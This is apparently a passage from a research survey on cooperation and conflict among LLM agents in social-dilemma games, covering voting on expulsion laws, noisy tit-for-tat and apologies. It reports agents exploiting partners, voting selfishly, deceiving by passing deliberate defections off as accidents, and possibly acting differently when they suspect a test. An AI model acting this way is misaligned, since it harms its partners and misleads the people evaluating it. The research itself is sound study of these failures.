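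Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguished most clearly between the collective and exploitative instructions, while GPT-5 Mini, also a recent model, distinguished less clearly. In the public-goods game, Claude's exploitative strategies all defected, and groups of them earned the minimum. In a game about a shared resource, Claude was the only model whose collective strategies achieved the best possible result at every group size. Mistral 7B, a much older model, wrote nearly the same strategies for both instructions. Its exploitative groups did better than Claude's, but only because it had barely followed the exploitative instruction.

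Mistral's code may have contributed to this. *Not a Monolith* (2026) warns that studies that use each provider's own tools to turn strategies into programs can confuse a model's disposition with its coding ability. Willis and colleagues had to discard some of Mistral's strategies because Mistral could not turn them into working programs, and they deliberately left logical errors in the rest uncorrected.

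A mistake by GPT-5 Mini led to what looked like conflict. In a game where at least half the group must contribute, its groups of 16 or more did very badly. Some of its strategies relied on a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled this out. The other players knew nothing about the rota, and when they didn't follow it, these strategies defected to punish them.

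Competition between users could keep bad outcomes common even as models improve. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and instruction earned the most. With groups of 64, exploitative Claude strategies prevailed in 298 of 300 simulations, and the final populations achieved only 5 to 20 per cent of the possible gain. The effect of competition also depends on the rules. When Tewolde and colleagues ran a similar simulation with repeated play, mediators or contracts, competition raised cooperation to 90 to 100 per cent.

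### Laws that the agents voted down

The fishing agents in Rehm's study could save their group but often chose not to. The five agents wrote laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and previewed its effects, and then the agents voted. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to avoid starving. The harshest lake shrank until it held 56 units. At that size, the group could take 28 units a round without reducing the stock, but needed 35 to keep all five agents alive.

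Four agents need exactly 28. If all five keep eating, the stock falls from 56 to 42 and then to 14, and the lake is empty a round later. Unless the group saved enough fish earlier, someone has to leave or starve.

Agents often proposed expelling members. Laws whose preview named the victim made up 17 per cent of proposals across all three lakes, but only 1.6 per cent of these laws passed, compared with 35 per cent of catch limits. On the harshest lake in the main experiment, only one of the 40 groups that could pass laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving.

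Ignorance is a poor explanation for these votes. Rehm replayed one law with small changes and found that it passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later. Two-thirds of the voters mentioned the delayed removal in their written reasons, so they had not simply overlooked it. In a separate test, a note explaining the food shortage barely changed votes on removing another agent, but notes about aims greatly changed agents' votes on their own removal. When the lake could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 34 per cent of the time with no note, 91 per cent after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after a note telling them to act in their own interest.

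These results point to the agents' aims as a cause, and some of the votes were plainly selfish. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would remove someone else and 3 per cent when they would remove Qwen itself. But selfishness doesn't explain why agents that a law would have spared also voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. They may have been unwilling to harm a colleague, or may have thought the law excessive. On the harshest lake, 91 of the 118 laws that named their victims would have expelled at least two members, although removing one would have been enough while the lake was full.

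Ability probably mattered as well. With extended reasoning, the number of groups that avoided starvation on the harshest lake rose from one in 40 to 11, and all 11 did so by removing members. Reasoning may have helped the groups find better laws or made them more willing to pass those laws. Groups also faced obstacles other than the vote. When one agent could enact laws alone, every expulsion law passed, but only six of 40 groups succeeded.

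"Failure" is an awkward word for what happened on this lake, because Rehm counts a run as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, and an expelled agent does not count as starved. The one group that succeeded on this lake in the main experiment had expelled four of its five members. A group that refused to expel anyone and lost only one member to hunger would have counted as a failure. When harvests cannot feed everyone, losing one member is not evidence of incompetence or ill will. Most groups did much worse, though. On average, 0.45 members survived in the main experiment, when the lake could have fed four.

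### Mistaking defection for error, and error for kindness

An observer who has seen many capability failures may start to excuse deliberate defection as another one. The explanations given by o1-mini's agents show that they understood the incentive to free-ride, though an observer might think they had missed the benefits of a common pool. Developers who treated this as a reasoning error might expect the next model to fix it, when that model might instead free-ride more effectively.

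The opposite mistake is to credit an agent with kindness when it only failed to find a profitable defection. In Tewolde and colleagues' one-off games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public-goods game, which made it look like the nicest of the six models. But in some cases it had identified the move that paid best and then chosen at random to "stay unpredictable". It also often failed to use the mediator when using it was in its own interest. In the games with the mediator, it got 24 per cent of the gain from cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 86 per cent. The same lack of skill could make GPT-4o look generous in one game and obstructive in another.

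Llama-3.3-70B may also have been less generous than its contributions suggest. In one explanation, it wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a pool of seven, that is false unless other members' rewards, or their contributions in later rounds, make up for the roughly 15 tokens it loses by contributing.

Some 2026 models make similar choices. Huynh and colleagues put each of their five models in a group with five programs that always contributed the maximum, so the group would reach its target without the model's help. They also tried programs that never contributed, which made the target unreachable. A selfish player would do best by giving nothing in both cases, but no model consistently did so, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. As with their contributions when there was no risk, the models may have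 been guessing what the researchers wanted, or they may have failed to recognize that contributing was pointless.

The last round of a game gives a simpler test, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, so it evidently understood that defecting in the last round could not be punished. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round 10. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just have failed to account for the round being the last. Researchers could ask the model, in a separate call, which move would earn more in round 10. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, the first explanation would be more likely.

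### What written reasoning can show

Many of these judgments rely on what the agents wrote. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the justifications agents gave for their decisions. Agents in groups that became more cooperative used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups where cooperation declined. But these arguments may be rationalisations, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' private thoughts may be too. They argue that patterns that recur across runs probably capture something real, but a model could also produce the same rationalisation every time.

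Rehm's ballots are more informative because the wording changed while the law stayed the same. Agents reported an ethical concern on at least 91 per cent of ballots under every wording, but their willingness to accept their own removal from the harshest lake ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Because the concern hardly varied, it cannot explain such large differences in the votes.

The voters' written reasons are better evidence of what they knew than of why they voted as they did. When the removal was delayed, GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned the removal in 95 per cent of its reasons and never voted for the law after mentioning it. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, voted for the law every time it mentioned the removal. The reasons are still useful because conflict requires an agent to act knowingly, and a written reason can show that it knew.

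The absence of a stated mistake is much weaker evidence. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to search the models' reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, and it almost never found one based on misunderstanding the rules. But an agent that has misread a rule usually doesn't detect the error, so its reasoning is unlikely to mention it.

Researchers can test an agent's stated reason by changing what it refers to. For example, an o1-mini agent said it was giving nothing because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. Researchers could rerun that turn with the agent in the group that allows punishment. If it still gave nothing, the missing enforcement was probably not the cause. Researchers should also check whether asking for reasons changes the choice. De Melo and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting explanations from their older models in separate runs.

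Models' behavior is also harder to interpret when they suspect a test. Some mention the suspicion in their reasoning, but others may not. Willis and colleagues tell models in the prompt that "standard game theory assumptions hold" and announce a tournament, which a model could easily take for an exam with a textbook answer. A model that thinks researchers are checking its safety might instead cooperate more than it otherwise would. To measure the effect, researchers could present the same decision to some agents as an experiment and to others as routine work, then compare their choices and reasons.

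## Can one agent's mistake start a real conflict?

One mistaken move can set off retaliation that lasts for the rest of a game. The mistake is a capability failure, but an agent that defects in response knows that its move will hurt its partner, so the run contains both a capability failure and a conflict. The answer to both counterfactual questions is yes, because the conflict would not have happened if the first agent had moved correctly or if the second had been more forgiving.

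### Two players who copy each other

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose A and B both play this way, and in round 3 A means to cooperate but defects by accident.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Each copies the other |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | A slips |
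| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A's slip |
| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | A copies B's retaliation |
| 6 | Cooperates | Defects | B copies A's retaliation |

This continues until a player makes another mistake. In a 20-round game with no other mistakes, the players defect 18 times, once by accident and 17 times on purpose, though neither meant to defect first. If they moved in turn instead of at the same time, every move after the first mistake would be a defection until the next mistake, as *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out.

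A second slip can end the retaliation or make it worse. If B slips in round 6 and cooperates, both players go back to cooperating. If A slips instead and defects, both players defect and then keep copying each other's defections.

To find where this leads, let ε be the chance that a move comes out as the opposite of what the player intended, and let *p*ₜ be the chance that a player cooperates in round *t*. A player cooperates if its partner cooperated last time and it doesn't slip, or if its partner defected and it does slip:

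*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)*p*ₜ + ε(1 − *p*ₜ).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

*p*ₜ₊₁ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(*p*ₜ − ½),

so the distance from one half shrinks by the same factor every round. Since *p*₁ = 1 − ε,

*p*ₜ = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵗ.

The last term shrinks towards zero for any error rate above zero and below one, so the chance of cooperation always approaches 50 per cent. It falls more slowly when errors are rarer. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance of cooperation is 55 per cent by round 10. With an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 77 per cent in round 30 and 57 per cent in round 100.

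When two agents play tit-for-tat, the long-run share of defections that are accidents equals the error rate. At an error rate of 1 per cent, 99 defections out of 100 are deliberate, but none would have happened without the accidents. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even arbitrarily low noise drastically reduces tit-for-tat's performance.

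### Generosity, contrition and patience

Molander's remedy is to sometimes cooperate regardless of what the partner did. If both players cooperate after one in three of the other's defections, the same kind of calculation gives a long-run cooperation rate of 97 per cent when the error rate is 1 per cent, and 79 per cent when the error rate is 10 per cent.

A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistake. In the example, A would recognise B's defection in round 4 as deserved and cooperate in round 5, ending the retaliation after two defections instead of 18. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition works even better against those that have. They also found that Pavlov, a strategy that changes its move whenever the last payoff was low,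 is not robust.

A third option is to retaliate only after two defections in a row. A single slip then has no consequences, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes.

| Remedy | One slip | One move that the partner misread | The same error every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | Repairs it after a while | Repairs it after a while | Does not repair it |
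| Contrition | Repairs it, if the player knows it slipped | Does not repair it | Does not repair it |
| Waiting for a second defection | Prevents retaliation | Prevents retaliation | Delays retaliation by one round |

Contrition fails when A cooperates and B mistakes this for a defection, because neither agent classes its own move as a wrong. B treats its retaliation as deserved, while A treats it as unprovoked.

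The last column matters most for language models. The classic remedies are designed for random errors, but an agent that has misread a rule will probably repeat its error. The farming agent that thought it was sending crates would send 4 units every round. Patience from its neighbour would only prolong the shortage, because the agent needs somebody to explain the form to it.

People seem to adopt some of these remedies without being taught. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most with a one-in-eight chance that any move would be reversed. Players learned when the software had reversed their own move, but not their partner's. In the games with errors where cooperation could pay, they cooperated 63 to 77 per cent of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in similar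 games without errors. Many waited for two defections before punishing. Fudenberg and colleagues attribute this leniency mainly to strategy rather than kindness.

Leniency can also invite exploitation. If a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, a selfish partner can defect every other round without being punished. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026), a fault in the communication channel had a similar effect by delaying retaliation. One agent wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and then defected again, knowingly exploiting the lack of retaliation.

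### How language models respond to a partner's defection

In the best-known early result, from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after that defection. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3, so its defections depended partly on how it interpreted the program's defection. But when they told it that the program would defect once and then always cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points.

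Some models from 2025 were no more forgiving. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* reports that after a partner exploited it, Gemini returned to cooperation 3.4 per cent of the time when each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, and 1.7 per cent of the time when the chance was 25 per cent. Those partners had defected on purpose, though, rather than by mistake.

The closest test of accidental defection is in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, where software reversed 10 per cent of the moves made by Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from 2025. The prompt included a warning that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. After a round in which both players defected, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation 9 per cent of the time if they couldn't communicate and 22 per cent if they could. The most comparable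 figure for people, from Fudenberg and colleagues' noisy games, is 18 to 33 per cent, though the two studies define a return to cooperation differently.

In one silent game, the agents cooperated until round 6, when one defected to "probe the opponent's strategy". They then retaliated out of step, much like the tit-for-tat players. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. The first defection was deliberate, so not every conflict in a noisy game starts with an accident.

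The same model can cooperate consistently when no artificial errors are added. In *The Memory Curse*, Gemma-3-12B cooperated in every round of a prisoner's dilemma, whether it could see one past round or 80. The comparison suggests that noise caused much of the loss of cooperation in the noisy game, but the games also differed in other ways. For example, Gemma expected a 99 per cent chance of another round in *The Memory Curse* and a 70 per cent chance in the noisy game.

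Messages help only if partners can believe them. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84 per cent of their signals that they would cooperate, sometimes by passing off a deliberate defection as an accident. Honest agents could not explain a reversed move or show contrition for it, because the harness listed the move in their history as something they "chose" and they had no way of knowing it was a mistake.

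### Apologies

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four recent models on what happens after one player defects and the other cooperates. Both players were copies of the same model. The experimenters assigned the first round's moves, and then each agent decided whether to apologise and chose its next move. These are the results when the offender apologised:

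| | Offender cooperated next | Wronged partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

Gemini's offenders nearly always apologised and made amends, but more than half of their partners defected. When one agent apologises and cooperates while the other defects, they repeat the tit-for-tat pattern with the roles reversed. If the agents had kept playing, the new offender might have apologised too.

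Claude's agents cooperated less when the offender did not apologise (41 per cent for the offender and 46 per cent for its partner). This doesn't prove that apologies increase cooperation, because the agents chose when to apologise, and an agent that apologises may already intend to cooperate. In 30 trials without any earlier history, both Mistral agents apologised after a one-sided defection, but then both defected.

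Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini offenders apologized and took on some of their partner's penalty, but not when Claude and Mistral offenders did the same. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar response to a sacrifice, in a game where two firms would earn the most together by producing 3.75 units each. When the researchers made one firm produce 5.625, the agent running the other raised its output to 5. When they then cut the offender's output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

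Neither of these experiments tests how an agent responds to an accident. Ufeoshi and colleagues' prompts said that the offender "chose" its move, so the wronged partner had no reason to suspect a mistake. Their agents also could not ask what had happened, because they could send a message only with an apology. In one of the GovSim conversations, an agent asked GPT-4o-mini why it had caught so much, but we don't know how often models ask before they retaliate.

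### When errors reward aggression

Errors can also make aggressive strategies more successful. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* simulated populations of model-written strategies. Each population began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral players, and successful types then replaced less successful ones.

| Author of the strategies | Aggressive players took over, no errors | Aggressive players took over, 10% errors |
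|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% |

The models wrote the same strategies in both columns, so their dispositions did not change. Cooperative strategies that respond to a partner's last move probably lost income to pointless retaliation, while strategies that defected anyway had less income to lose.

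### Counting the first defection and the rest

In the 20-round example, 45 per cent of all moves are defections, and reporting only that figure would make two cooperative players look hostile. Counting accidents, retaliation and unprovoked deliberate defections separately is more informative, because tit-for-tat players never defect deliberately without provocation, however often they defect by accident.

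*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation as defecting in the round after the partner defects. This is easy to measure but misses grudges, where an agent keeps defecting after its partner has gone back to cooperating. Nearly all of GPT-4's defections against the program came right after rounds in which the program had cooperated, so they would count as unprovoked under this definition.

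Researchers can identify accidents by logging both the move an agent intended and the move the game carried out. This also reveals default moves that the harness enters when it can't read an answer. In the Gemma experiment, the researchers used the model's internal activations to distinguish deliberate lies from reversed moves perfectly. But they read the activations just as the model was stating its intended move, so they could have learned the same thing from its written answer.

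Agents that regularly alternate between cooperating and defecting may not be retaliating. Without messages, the small models in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* changed their move in 63.8 per cent of rounds. Many pairs switched together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. Two tit-for-tat players can't produce that pattern without further errors, because once they make the same move they keep making it. The small models also switched in a harmony game, where defecting gained them nothing, so the pattern looks more like a failure to settle on a move than retaliation.

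### Replaying the run with the mistake corrected

To find out whether an early mistake caused a later conflict, a researcher can correct the mistake and let the game continue from there. *SODE* (2026) records the round in which each agent first defects against each partner. The researcher can restore the game to that round, replace the accidental defection with the intended cooperation, and have both agents choose their later moves again. The old moves can't be reused because the partner's retaliation was a response to the mistake.

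The first defection isn't always the cause of a conflict, because the partner may have forgiven it and come into conflict over something else ten rounds later. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) therefore calls an error decisive only if correcting it turns failure into success, and attributes the failure to the earliest such error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same rule and notes that the visible symptom may appear after the decisive error.

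In the tit-for-tat example, all 18 defections pass this test. Replacing any one of them with cooperation in the replay leaves both players cooperating from then on. Choosing the earliest correctly identifies A's slip as the start of the quarrel. That doesn't excuse the players for continuing it, since either could have ended it at any point by forgiving once.

### When outcomes vary by chance

One corrected replay proves little, so, as with the Diplomacy turns, the researcher needs many replays with the mistake corrected and as many with it left in. Suppose cooperation returns in 21 of 30 corrected replays and 6 of 30 uncorrected ones. The difference is 50 percentage points, give or take about 22, so the mistake clearly mattered. With so few replays, a difference of 15 points could easily be luck. In a related approach, *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step,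 under the same random policy, and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. It also has a method for steps whose effects depend on one another.

Later errors can hide the effect of an earlier one. With tit-for-tat players and a 10 per cent error rate, cooperation one round after a mistaken move is 90 per cent if the researcher corrected the move and 50 per cent if not. Ten rounds after the move, the figures are 55 and 50 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the end of the game would conclude that the mistake hardly mattered, even though it set off retaliation.

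Repeating the original accidents in the same rounds doesn't fully solve this problem. If a later accidental reversal of a move ended the conflict in the original run, a reversal in the same round would start a new one in the corrected run, where the players are at peace. Switching off the artificial errors in both sets of replays after the disputed move is better, though the models can still make mistakes of their own.

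Finding the step that caused a failure can also be difficult. The best automated method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* identified the decisive step in 8.77 per cent of failures in one hand-built system. A log of intended moves makes that step much easier to find in a simple game, but the decisive error may also be a misread message several rounds before anyone defects.

Correcting an agent's move leaves the belief behind it unchanged. If the farming agent still thinks the form counts crates, changing its 4 to 40 in round 4 only delays the trouble until round 5, when it enters 4 again. The replay would then make the mistake look harmless. The researcher should instead correct the agent's understanding of the form and let it choose the number itself.
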